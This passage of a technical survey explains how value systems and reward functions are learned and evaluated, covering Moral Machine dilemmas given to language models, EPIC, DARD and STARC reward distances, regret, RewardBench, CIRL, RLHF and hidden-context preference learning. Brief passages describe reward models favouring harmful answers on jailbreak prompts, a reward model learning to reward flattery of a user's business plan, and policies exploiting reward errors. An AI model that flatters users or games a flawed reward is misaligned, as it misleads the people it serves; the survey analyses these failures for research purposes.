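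Agrawal and colleagues explain the second pattern by suggesting that children don't fully understand that they are breaking a rule. A penalty for each person who crosses illegally, instead of one for the whole side, would also make the girl's side worse when an adult joins it. But it should have a similar effect when the old woman's side crosses illegally, and the experiment mostly found no significant change in the other conditions. Their explanation therefore seems better, though the experiment didn't ask people for their reasons.

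These results suggest that a value system learned as a list of separately scored values can predict almost as well as a neural network while leaving out real moral distinctions. Comparing accuracy alone would not have revealed that people hold a child less responsible than an adult.

### Giving the dilemmas to language models

Researchers now estimate the same nine effects for language models. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 75 model configurations, with between 0.27 billion and 1 trillion parameters, on up to 10,000 generated dilemmas each. It measures the distance between a model and people as

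distance = √(Σ (model's AMCE − human AMCE)²),

summed over the nine factors. Larger models came closer to the human average, roughly following a power law.

A model can move closer to the human average without getting better at moral judgement. The average includes preferences about gender, fitness and status that most people, when asked, don't want a car to act on. It also includes the effect of 0.49 for age, although a German ethics commission proposed in 2017 forbidding cars to distinguish between people by age. A model that followed this rule would be at a distance of at least 0.49 from the average, while a model that moved closer by becoming more willing to sacrifice the old would seem, by this measure, to have improved.

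Comparisons between models and particular groups of people depend on how researchers construct the human baseline. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) gives language models personas and compares their answers with those of matching groups of people. For Eastern and Western cultures, it averages effects across countries, weighting each country by its sample size. National samples in the original study ranged from 101 to 448,125 people, so one country can count over 4,000 times as much as another. A model could therefore match the "Western" baseline by answering like people in the few countries with the most volunteers.

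Some models refuse to answer. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), which fine-tunes models to follow different moral principles and then gives them the dilemmas, reports frequent refusals in initial tests and attributes them to built-in safety mechanisms. A refusal may reflect only safety training, but it is also the only way a model can avoid ranking the victims. If researchers discard refusals or reword the prompt until the model picks a side, they bring back the forced choice that Bigman and Gray objected to. Adding an option to ignore personal features, and reporting refusals separately, would show how much of a model's apparent preference depends on having to choose.

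## How can one tell whether a learned value system is correct?

In the Moral Machine data, a model could predict people's choices about as well as a neural network and still leave out distinctions that people make, so accurate prediction is only one test of a learned value system. In a simulation, researchers choose the true weights and rewards, so they can also compare the learned weights, behaviour and reward function with the true ones, or measure how much an agent would lose by acting on the learned reward. A learned value system can pass some of these tests and fail others.

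### Weights, choices and behaviour

The most direct test measures how far the learned weights ŵ are from the true weights w:

distance = ½ × (|ŵ₁ − w₁| + … + |ŵₘ − wₘ|).

Suppose the driver in the two-route example has an efficiency weight of 0.67, and two programs estimate it as 0.55 and 0.74. The second estimate is closer, but only the first correctly predicts that she takes the highway, because a driver switches to the city route at a weight of 0.73. The distance between the estimated and true weights also means little if the learned grounding uses different units from the true one.

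Accuracy on unseen comparisons is the "agreement" already reported for Firefighters and Roadworld:

accuracy = pairs ranked the same way / all pairs.

High accuracy can be weak evidence that a program has learned the right weights. Suppose the differences between options on two values are independent, normally distributed and equally large on average. Two sets of weights then disagree on a share θ/180° of pairs, where θ is the angle between them when drawn as arrows on a graph. A program that swapped the driver's two weights would still rank 80% of pairs correctly, and one that learned nothing and weighted both values equally would reach 90%. Reports of accuracy should therefore include the accuracy of equal weights for comparison.

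To compare behaviour, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use the average difference in visit counts:

TVC = Σ |μ̂(s, a) − μ(s, a)| / number of state-action pairs.

As in Firefighters, the large denominator makes any difference look small. Dividing half the sum by the length of a run would give a number that is easier to interpret. The weights can be wrong even when the match is perfect, as they were in Roadworld.

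The last test, regret, measures what an agent loses when a program acts on the learned reward:

regret = J(π*) − J(π̂).

Regret is J(π*) − J(π̂), where J is a policy's average true score, π* is the best policy under the true reward, and π̂ is the policy trained on the learned reward. The program that estimated 0.74 would send the driver through the city, which scores −1.87 for her, instead of along the highway, which scores −1.80, so its regret is 0.07. If the ring road is also available, her worst option scores −2.33, and the regret is about an eighth of the difference between her best and worst routes.

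Measuring regret requires training a policy, which can take a lot of computation. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) add, in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, that a good reward will look bad if training fails, and that the result applies only to the environment where the policy was tested.

### Comparing reward functions directly

Gleave and colleagues compare reward functions directly, using a method called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). It first removes differences that never affect which policy is best. Subtracting one function from the other isn't enough, because doubling every reward can create a large difference without changing any rankings, and a function with tiny rewards is very close to its own negative, which reverses every ranking.

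The first step removes potential shaping, such as a bonus of 5 for driving onto a bridge followed by a penalty of 5 for leaving it. It replaces the reward for moving from s to s′ with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where E is an average over randomly chosen states S and S′ and actions A. The first term inside the brackets is the average reward for moves out of s′. If s′ is the bridge and γ is 1, the penalty for leaving lowers this average by 5, which cancels the bonus for driving on. The second term does the same for s, and the third removes any constant left over.

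The second step takes the correlation ρ between the two converted reward functions over a chosen set of moves, called the coverage distribution:

EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2).

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

Correlation ignores scale, so checking a grounding one value at a time can be misleading. If a program doubled all the efficiency rewards, the EPIC distances for efficiency and sustainability would both be 0, yet the driver would seem to prefer the city route. It is safer to combine the rewards first and compute the distance for several sets of weights.

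### Five car parks

EPIC and regret can disagree. For example, a driver picks one of five car parks, and the reward depends only on which one she reaches. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that in such cases EPIC needs only the plain correlation between the two rewards. All five car parks count equally here.

| | True reward | Program 1 | Program 2 |
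|---|---|---|---|
| Car park A | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Car park B | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Car park C | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Car park D | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Car park E | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| EPIC distance | | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| Regret | | 1 | 0 |
| Regret when A is closed | | 0 | 3 |

Program 1 has the better reward function by accuracy and EPIC distance, but it sends the driver to her second choice. Program 2 gets her favourite right and almost everything else wrong. Gleave and colleagues warn that such a program seems reliable until the favourite becomes unavailable.

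The driver loses 1 point with program 1 whenever A is open and 3 points with program 2 whenever A is closed, so program 2 is better for her unless A is closed more than a quarter of the time. A regret figure should therefore come with a description of the settings it covers.

### Rewards for impossible moves

EPIC's first step averages over all pairs of states, including pairs with no direct connection. On a road network, it would use the learned reward for jumping from one end of the city to the other. The program has no data on such jumps, so its rewards for them are arbitrary.

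Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, solve this with a model of how actions change the state. Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) uses

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)],

where S′ is now a state the agent could reach from s, and S″ one it could reach from s′. The last term can still pair states that don't connect, but they are at least close together. DARD then uses the same correlation formula as EPIC.

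In one experiment, a simulated robot arm had to reach a target. Wulfe and colleagues learned one reward from numerical scores and another from pairwise comparisons, then trained policies on both. With moves collected by taking random actions, the averages over five runs were:

| Reward used for training | EPIC distance from true reward | DARD distance from true reward | Policy's true return |
|---|---|---|---|
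| True reward | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Learned from scores | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

DARD ranks the two learned rewards correctly, while EPIC reverses them. But nobody could tell from the DARD distances of 0.050 and 0.064 that one policy works perfectly and the other fails.

DARD is sensitive to noise when neighbouring moves earn nearly the same reward, as they do for a robot that moves in very short steps. It also assumes that the environment will stay the same, so it would be a poor choice for a planner whose city is about to open new roads.

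### From distance to worst-case regret

Ideally, a small distance would guarantee a small loss. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, describe a family of distances with this property. They compute one as follows:

1. Convert each reward function to a standard form, for example c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]. S′ is the random next state after action a, and V is the expected future reward under some fixed policy, such as acting at random.
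2. Divide the result by its overall size.
3. Measure the distance between the two results, for example by adding up the absolute differences.

The first step removes potential shaping and any differences in reward between possible next states that average out. For example, an even chance of a reward of 0 or 2 becomes equivalent to a guaranteed reward of 1. The final distance is 0 exactly when the two reward functions rank all policies the same way.

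Skalse and colleagues define worst-case regret as the most an agent could lose by switching from any policy to another that the learned reward rates at least as highly. They prove that

L × distance ≤ worst-case regret / range ≤ U × distance,

where the range is the difference between the best and worst achievable true scores, and L and U are positive constants for a given environment. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case regret. EPIC has no such guarantee, because its bound on regret grows with the size of the rewards, which potential shaping can inflate without changing the differences between policies.

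In the car park example, the worst switch under program 2 is from using A on three days out of four and B on the fourth to using E every day. Program 2 gives both plans an average of 3, but the true average falls from 3.75 to 0. The worst switch under program 1 lowers the true average by 1.75. Program 1 therefore has the lower worst-case regret, although program 2 had the lower ordinary regret while A was open.

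Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. The distance between two rewards correlated with regret at 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD, and at 0.86 for a comparable STARC distance. Estimates of these distances are less reliable in larger environments. For a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped version of it was 0.90 when it should have been 0, and the distance to the opposite reward was 1.71. The two distances were in the right order, so such estimates could help researchers choose between learned rewards, but not certify that one is good enough.

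### Low training error with high regret

A reward function can predict choices well and still lead to a bad policy, as SVSL's did in Firefighters. Skalse and colleagues attribute this problem to the new situations a trained policy encounters.

The size of the problem is easy to work out for a single choice. Let ε be the average error of the learned scores over the training data, x* the best option and x̂ the one the program picks. Then

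regret ≤ error at x* + error at x̂ ≤ ε / q,

where q is the share of the data on x* or x̂, whichever is smaller. The first step holds because the program picks x̂ only if its learned score is at least as high as that of x*. The second holds because an error on a rare option hardly raises the average. If ε is 0.01 and both options make up at least 10% of the data, the regret is at most 0.1. If one of them makes up only 0.1%, the regret could be as high as 10.

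For example, suppose one of 1,000 recorded drives used a shortcut that floods, and its true score is 9 points below that of the best route. If the program scores this drive 10 points too high and all the others correctly, its average error is 0.01. But it will send every driver through the flood, and its regret will be 9.

Low training error guarantees low regret only if the error is small relative to how often the data include the options that matter. This is hard to achieve when the options are whole routes, because a choice of three roads at each of ten junctions gives 59,049 routes. If a route's reward is the sum of its roads' rewards, the data need to cover every road but not every route.

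The bound that Gleave and colleagues prove for EPIC depends on a similar condition:

regret ≤ 16 × K × ‖R‖ × EPIC distance / (1 − γ).

‖R‖ is the size of the true reward. K must be large enough that, at every step of the optimal policies for the two rewards, no move is more than K times as likely as it is in the coverage distribution. With γ = 0.95, K = 10 and ‖R‖ = 1, the bound is 3,200 times the distance. If all rewards lie between −1 and 1, the returns of any two policies differ by at most 40, so the bound is informative only when the distance is below 0.0125.

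A better learning algorithm can't always help, because two different true rewards may produce almost the same data while calling for different actions. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) constructs a set of such rewards and proves that, for any algorithm, some reward in the set leads to an expected regret of at least a quarter of the maximum.

One remedy is to give more weight in training to comparisons whose trajectories the new policy is more likely to produce. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives error bounds for this approach. Reweighting can't correct errors on trajectories that are missing from the data, so a program also needs new judgements of what its policy does.

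### Do benchmark scores predict results?

Researchers who train language models face the same question on a larger scale. They use reward models to score a language model's answers, and benchmarks to test how often those scores are right. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested over 100 reward models on 1,865 prompts. For most prompts, the reward model had to score the one correct answer above three wrong ones, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The best model averaged 84.1% across six areas but only 66.3% on following precise instructions.

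The benchmark scores were a good guide to how well a reward model could pick the best of several answers, but a less reliable guide to how well it would work in training. Training results could be much worse if the reward model and the language model came from different families, so choosing the highest-scoring reward model didn't ensure a good outcome. The flooded shortcut suggests a possible reason. Picking from a few answers stays close to what the language model already writes, whereas training can lead it to write answers unlike any in the benchmark.

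The benchmark's use of questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, would be worth copying for value systems. A reward model does well on these questions if it scores every correct answer above the wrong ones, and if the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. A similar test for a route planner would check that it doesn't exaggerate differences between routes a driver finds equally good.

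Individual preferences seem harder to test. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared reward models' order on its benchmark with their order in actual use. The rank correlation was 0.26 when the models were used to pick the best answer and 0.37 when they were used for training. Two earlier benchmarks adapted for the same purpose reached at most 0.14. These figures are consistent with a comparison of only six reward models. If so, a correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The new benchmark may be better than the earlier two, but these results are weak evidence that it predicts which reward model will work best.

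### Testing without true weights

Nobody can compute the weight distance or regret for a real driver, because her true weights are unknown. The easiest substitute is to fit the weights to some of her choices and predict the rest. Her own consistency limits how accurate the predictions can be. If she gives the same answer to a share r of repeated questions, and r is at least one half, the highest accuracy any fixed set of predictions can reach is

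(1 + √(2r − 1)) / 2,

or less if some questions are harder for her than others. Someone who repeats her answer 76% of the time is predictable at most 86% of the time. An accuracy of 84% would be excellent for her and mediocre for someone who never wavers.

Most held-out choices also can't distinguish between rival explanations. If two candidate value systems disagree on a tenth of all pairs of options, only about ten of 100 held-out choices will help decide between them. Asking about pairs on which they disagree is more efficient.

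Choices in a new setting are a harder test and probably a better one. Suppose the driver moves to another city. The program keeps her weights, calculates how well each new route aligns with the values, and predicts which routes she will take. Researchers could compare these predictions with those of a scoring function fitted to her old routes without separate values. If the value system predicts no better, separating the values has not helped with prediction. Poor predictions are harder to interpret than good ones, because her priorities may have changed with the move.

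Researchers could also ask whether she recognises herself in the result. Weights of 0.67 and 0.33 would mean little to her, so the program should translate them into trades, such as how many minutes she would give up to save a litre of fuel. People may agree with any plausible description, so a fair test would show her two profiles, her own and another driver's, without saying which is which. If 20 drivers took the test and were only guessing, the probability that 15 or more would pick their own profile is about 2%. Some drivers may recognise their profile and wish it were different, in which case it describes their choices well but is a poor guide to what they want a program to do.

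Variables that the program did not use in training provide a further check, as trip purpose did in the Swiss train study. But they can't confirm a particular weight, and a correlation between these variables and the learned weights can have causes other than people's values. For example, if people on low incomes have a high weight on cost, the weight may reflect what they can afford more than what they value.

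When the true reward function is unknown, Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping similar reward functions learned by different methods or from different data. A large group is more likely to be right, because several methods or datasets led to similar results. But methods that share an assumption, such as an incomplete list of values, can lead to the same mistake.

Before trusting weights estimated from nine choices per passenger, researchers can run a final check with simulated passengers whose weights are known. The simulated passengers answer the same nine questions with realistic errors, and researchers measure how well the program recovers their weights. If it can't recover the weights of simulated passengers who fit its assumptions, it is unlikely to recover those of real ones.

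### Choosing a test for the purpose

A value system that describes a person must have the right weights, and accurately predicting her usual choices isn't enough to show that it does. The most relevant tests are checking that the method recovers the weights from simulated answers, asking her to choose between two profiles, and confirming that her understanding of each value matches the grounding.

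The natural test of a program meant to predict a person's choices is how well it predicts choices held out of its training data, provided that these resemble the ones it will have to predict in use. If the person's options change, the program needs a new test.

A program that acts for a person should keep her regret low, even in situations that are rare in its data. Before it is allowed to act, she could compare its policy's choices with some alternatives, and its designers could look for cases where it does badly. The program can also limit her possible regret without her exact weights. Suppose the driver's efficiency weight is known only to lie between 0 and 0.727. On her second trip, her regret could be at most 0.23 if the program chooses the highway and up to 0.5 if it chooses the other route, so it should choose the highway if it can't ask her.

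## How does this work differ from reward learning in AI safety?

Researchers in AI safety also infer what people want from their behaviour and choices, usually so that a capable system will pursue it. Two of their approaches closely resemble value-system learning. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a machine works with a person and gradually learns her reward function. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, a program fits a reward function to their choices, and developers train a system to earn a high reward. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues point out that rewards learned in these ways are generally not linked to specific values.

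| | Value-system learning | CIRL | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the program observes | Judgements about each value, plus overall choices or behaviour | A person's actions in a shared task, including attempts to teach | Comparisons of whole outputs |
| What it learns | A grounding and value weights | A probability distribution over the person's possible rewards | One reward function |
| Are the values named? | Yes, in advance | No | Usually not |
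| Whose preferences count | Each agent's or each cluster's | One person's | Those of all the annotators, pooled |
| What the result is for | Explaining choices and acting for people with different priorities | Helping the person while still learning | Training a system, such as a chatbot |
| Largest tests | 388 train passengers; simulations with up to 1,200 states | Small simulated tasks | Commercial chatbots |

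### Learning alongside a person

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes two problems with using ordinary IRL to align a robot with a person. The first is that a robot that copied the reward function of someone who wants coffee every morning would try to get coffee for itself instead of making it for her. Having the robot maximise her reward easily fixes this. The harder problem is that IRL assumes she acts as if nobody were watching. If she makes coffee as efficiently as possible, she never shows the robot where she keeps the spare coffee.

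CIRL therefore treats the task as a game between the person and the robot. Both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state s, the person's action a_H, the robot's action a_R and parameters θ that only the person knows. The robot starts with a probability distribution over θ and updates it after each of the person's actions. Since they share the reward, the person benefits from teaching the robot and the robot benefits from learning.

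One of the paper's examples shows why the best demonstration may not be the best action. A person and a robot make office supplies. The person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, so θ works like a value weight. She first makes two items of her choice, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02 to her. A robot that expects her to do whatever is best in the short term would conclude that θ is below 0.5 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth only 1, but the robot concludes that θ is exactly 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. Making one of each is better for her whenever θ is between 0.446 and 0.554.

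Algorithm 2, which learns value weights from behaviour, also assumes that agents only pursue their own reward. A driver who knows that a route planner is learning from her trips might take a greener road than she otherwise would, to show it that she values sustainability. The planner would then overestimate how much she cares about it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested teaching in a simulated grid where the reward was a weighted sum of three or ten features. The robot used maximum-entropy IRL, the same kind of algorithm that recovers value weights. The simulated person chose the trajectory τ with the highest value of

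reward of τ − η × ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²,

where φ(τ) lists the feature totals along τ, φ_θ lists the totals the robot would expect from someone with parameters θ, and η sets how much teaching matters. A person who only maximised her reward went straight to the best spot and stayed there. A person who taught also visited the other good area, so the robot learned about both. Across 500 randomly drawn rewards, teaching led to lower regret and more accurate estimates of the reward. No real people took part, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would teach in this way.

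Once the robot has to act alone, its best policy is to maximise the average of the rewards it still considers possible. Suppose a driver's efficiency weight is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.727. At the average weight of 0.36, the highway scores 0.14 higher on her second trip. Algorithm 2 returns a single set of weights with no measure of uncertainty, so a program that uses it can't tell when to ask her.

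CIRL requires a lot of computation because it keeps track of what the robot believes. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced this computation exponentially by using the fact that the person already knows everything relevant. The method also works when the person isn't perfectly rational. It made larger problems solvable, but they were still far smaller than the tasks people give to chatbots.

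### One score from many people

Christiano and colleagues described the method behind RLHF in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). A person watches two short segments of a program's behaviour and says which is better. The program uses the Bradley-Terry formula to fit a reward function to these answers, trains a policy on that reward and shows the person new segments. The person doesn't need to understand the algorithm.

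The method also needs relatively little feedback. According to *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), a survey, people may have to judge as little as 1% of the program's actions. The program trains several reward models and selects for human feedback the segments on which their predictions vary most.

For chatbots, the segments are usually two answers to the same prompt. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimisation.

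Value-system learning borrows from this work. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues adapted the method of Christiano and colleagues to learn their groundings.

### What the single score averages

People have different reasons for preferring one answer to another, and the reward model's input usually omits those reasons. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the model's input, such as the annotator's identity, mood or instructions.

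They prove that the learned score ranks options by their Borda count, a quantity from voting theory. The Borda count of an option a is

BC(a) = (1/n) × Σ P(a preferred to b),

where n is the number of options, the sum runs over every option b, and comparing a with itself counts as one half. The probability is the share of all contexts in which a wins. The result assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and a reward model flexible enough to give each option any score.

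The three routes from the earlier examples show how this differs from an ordinary average. Suppose 60% of drivers give efficiency a weight of 0.8 and 40% give it a weight of 0.3. Each driver always picks the route that scores higher for her, and the program pools all the answers.

| | City route | Highway | Ring road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for the 60% | −1.84 | −1.92 | −2.60 |
| Score for the 40% | −1.94 | −1.47 | −1.60 |
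| Average score | −1.88 | −1.74 | −2.20 |
| Borda count with all three routes | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| Borda count without the ring road | 0.55 | 0.45 | |

With all three routes in the data, the highway ranks first. If nobody is asked about the ring road, the city route ranks first, although no driver's preferences have changed. Including the ring road raises the highway's rank because everyone prefers the highway to the ring road, while 40% prefer the ring road to the city route.

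The Borda count also lets people gain by misreporting their preferences. If the majority pretended to prefer the ring road to the highway, the highway's count would fall to 0.43 and the city route would win with 0.57. To do this, drivers would need to know roughly how others will answer, but annotators who share a political aim, for instance, might be able to coordinate.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose these users are 80% of the total and lose 1 point of benefit each time the chatbot mentions the grant, while the other 20% gain 20 points. Mentioning the grant benefits users by 3.2 points on average, but responses that mention it lose 80% of the comparisons, so the reward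 model learns to score them lower.

A comparison records only which option someone prefers, so a strong preference counts the same as a weak one. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always use pooled comparisons to recover the ranking of options by average benefit, however many comparisons it has. Preference learning recovers that ranking if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option, independently of the others. Content about the Pell Grant breaks this condition because its benefit varies far more between users than the benefit of other content. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that giving more weight to strong preferences could let a small group with extreme views dominate.

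Learning separate value systems would avoid some of this pooling. A program that recovered both groups' weights would send 60% of the drivers through the city and the rest along the highway. But a planner who can improve only one road still has to choose between the groups. Averaging their value systems would require scores that are comparable in size across people, a problem Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues leave to future work.

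The Borda result also applies to a shared grounding learned from many people's yes-or-no judgements, because each judge's identity is hidden context there too. Naming a value doesn't stop the program from pooling disagreements about what the value means, but it helps researchers find those disagreements.

### Finding a hidden conflict

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their theory on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of comparisons between chatbot answers. Annotators had chosen the more helpful and honest answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. A reward model trained on both halves gets no information about which instruction applied.

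They measured how often a reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on prompts designed to trick chatbots (the jailbreak rate). They also measured how often the model agreed with annotators about which answer to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

| Reward model | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
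| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, average score | Both | 30.5–32.1% | 66.2–68.4% |
| Distributional, cautious score | Both | 13.4–20.3% | 66.2–66.4% |

The last two rows show their proposed remedy, distributional preference learning, in two versions. Instead of a single score, the model gives each answer a range of scores. One version learns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer, and predicts

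P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An answer that some annotators would love and others would hate gets a large σ.

An answer's cautious score is the level its score falls below in only 1% of contexts. For example, an answer with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has a cautious score of about 0.8. One with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2 has a cautious score of about −1.7, so the model ranks the first answer higher despite its lower mean. The improvement in the table comes from this caution, since ranking answers by average score made the jailbreak rate higher than the standard model's.

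The method can also measure how much of the variation in scores comes from the answers and how much from hidden context. In the version with means and standard deviations, the answers accounted for 89% of the variation in the helpfulness data and 77% in the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were combined. A developer could tell from the lower figure that something was missing, but not that it was a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness.

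A program with named values would have kept judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness separate from the start. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that developers could train a separate model for each if they knew which instruction each annotator had followed. But developers often have no record of the relevant context, and two annotators may read the same instruction differently without anyone noticing.

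### Reward models with separate attributes

Some reward models for chatbots now produce several scores for each answer. In the HelpSteer datasets, which Nvidia began releasing in 2023, annotators rate each answer from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. ArmoRM, a reward model from 2024, predicts 19 ratings of this kind. A second network uses the prompt to compute non-negative weights for combining them. For example, it might give correctness more weight for a medical question than for a request for a poem.

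ArmoRM is close to a grounding with weights that depend on context. The main difference is that its weights depend on the prompt, not on the person who sends it. Two people who send the same prompt get the same weights, even if one wants a careful answer and the other a short one. Its developers also fitted the weights to pooled comparisons, so disagreements between annotators remain hidden.

The attributes are partly matters of style. Some people like long answers and others dislike them, but a non-negative weight on verbosity can't express a dislike.

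### Rewards for groups and individuals

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues adapted their clustering step from MaxMin-RLHF, which learns a separate reward function for each group of people with similar preferences. MaxMin-RLHF then trains one policy to do as well as possible for the worst-off group. In the route example, the worst-off group scores −1.94 if everyone takes the city route, −1.92 on the highway and −2.60 on the ring road. The method would therefore choose the highway even if 95% of drivers preferred the city route.

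Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues instead train a policy for each cluster, which suits a route planner because drivers can take different roads. A single policy makes more sense for decisions that bind everyone, such as where to build a road. The groups in MaxMin-RLHF are also harder to interpret. Its reward functions could show that two groups rank the routes differently, but not that one cares more about fuel.

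Other methods describe each person by a user embedding, a list of numbers that the program infers from her past answers and feeds into a shared reward model. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues concede that their method needs more data for a new person than embedding methods do. But a driver can read her value weights and object to them, which she can't do with an embedding because she can't interpret its numbers.

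### Values in words

Two recent methods look for the reasons behind preferences without starting from a fixed list. Sorensen and colleagues (2025) use a language model to turn a person's past ratings into a value profile, a short description in plain language of what she seems to care about. A second model predicts her other ratings from the profile. They report that the profiles keep more than 70% of the useful information in the original ratings.

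Inverse Constitutional AI (Findeis et al., 2024) looks for principles that explain a whole set of comparisons. A language model proposes principles, such as "prefer the answer that admits uncertainty", that could account for particular choices. The method then groups similar proposals, checks how well each one predicts people's choices and keeps the best.

Like open questions asked by a language model, these methods can find a value that nobody had listed. But the grounding now comes from the language model that reads the text, and it might interpret the "fairness" in Berta's profile as give and take. A longer profile could explain what she means, and she could correct the profile herself more easily than a neural network for fairness.

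A principle that predicts people's choices may not be their reason for making them. If thorough answers tend to be long, "prefer longer answers" could fit the data well even though nobody wanted extra words. A chatbot trained to follow that principle would pad its answers. Asking people to compare a long, empty answer with a short, thorough one would show whether they prefer length or thoroughness.

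### What names make possible

Named values let people correct one part of a system without retraining the rest. If a driver starts to care more about comfort, she can raise its weight directly. With a single score, she would have to answer new questions until the program had learned the change. Names also help people locate disagreements, as with Berta and Carmen. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues argue that RLHF usually lacks this intermediate step and so mixes preferences with goals.

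These advantages depend on the names being accurate. A score labelled "comfort" may come from a neural network that has learned something else, as may have happened in the Swiss train study. Someone who adjusts the weight on comfort would then change the system's behaviour in ways she didn't intend, and the label would give her false confidence that an unlabelled score wouldn't.

The best argument for a single score is that nobody has to decide beforehand what matters. An annotator can reject an answer because it is wrong, rude, dangerous or simply odd, and the reward model can learn from all these reactions. A chatbot handles questions about medicine, law, programming and family quarrels, and a value-system approach would need a list of values and a grounding that worked across all these subjects. It would also need more judgements, since comparing two answers on three values and then choosing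 one overall takes four judgements instead of one.

Developers have shown that RLHF works at this scale, but nobody has yet shown the same for value-system learning. In the Swiss train study, the closest to a direct comparison, the single scoring function also fitted the choices better, though perhaps by memorising some of them. Naming the values in a reward doesn't remove the limits on what choices can reveal, or make it harder for a policy to exploit errors in the reward.

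A developer could combine the two approaches by training a general score on overall comparisons and keeping separate scores for a few values that people often disagree about or that matter most for safety. The general score would cover considerations missing from the list, and the separate scores would show when a high general score hid a low score on a listed value. The HH-RLHF results suggest that harmlessness would be a good candidate for a separate score.

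### Are preferences the right target?

Both approaches assume that an AI system should aim to satisfy people's preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object to this premise in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that preferences leave out much of what values mean to people, and that some values may be impossible to rank against each other. They also doubt that people must maximise the satisfaction of their preferences to reason well. In their view, an AI system should follow standards that suit its role and that the people it affects have negotiated and agreed on.

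Suppose a user consistently prefers answers that flatter her business plan. A reward model trained on her choices learns to score flattery highly, and more data about her preferences wouldn't change that. A good adviser would still tell her about the plan's weaknesses, because honesty is part of an adviser's job.

The objection applies most directly to RLHF, which records a person's choice between two answers but not the reasons for it. Value-system learning recovers some of those reasons by asking about each value separately. It could represent the adviser's honesty as a value and show that the user gives it little weight, but her weights would still determine how honest the adviser should be. It also defines a value system as a complete ranking, which assumes that she can compare any two options. Someone who can't say whether a friendship matters more than a career isn't indifferent between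 them, so recording a tie would misrepresent her.

CIRL faces the same objection, since the robot's only aim is to maximise the person's reward. The robot's uncertainty about that reward makes it more careful about what she wants, but gives it no reason to consider anyone else unless her reward already includes them.

On the other hand, people would still need a way to agree on standards, and their judgements about particular cases are useful evidence. Anderson and Anderson's program, for example, infers duties from ethicists' verdicts, not from what the ethicists would like for themselves. The same kind of data can therefore be evidence of preferences or of standards, depending on whether people are asked which answer they would rather receive or which answer a good adviser should give.

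Some RLHF data already consists of judgements against a standard rather than personal preferences. For example, the HH-RLHF annotators who chose the less harmful answer were applying the developer's instruction. Similarly, the experts who would supply a grounding for professionalism are asked what good firefighters do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would change who sets these standards, since at present a developer or researcher usually writes the instructions without negotiating them with the people affected.

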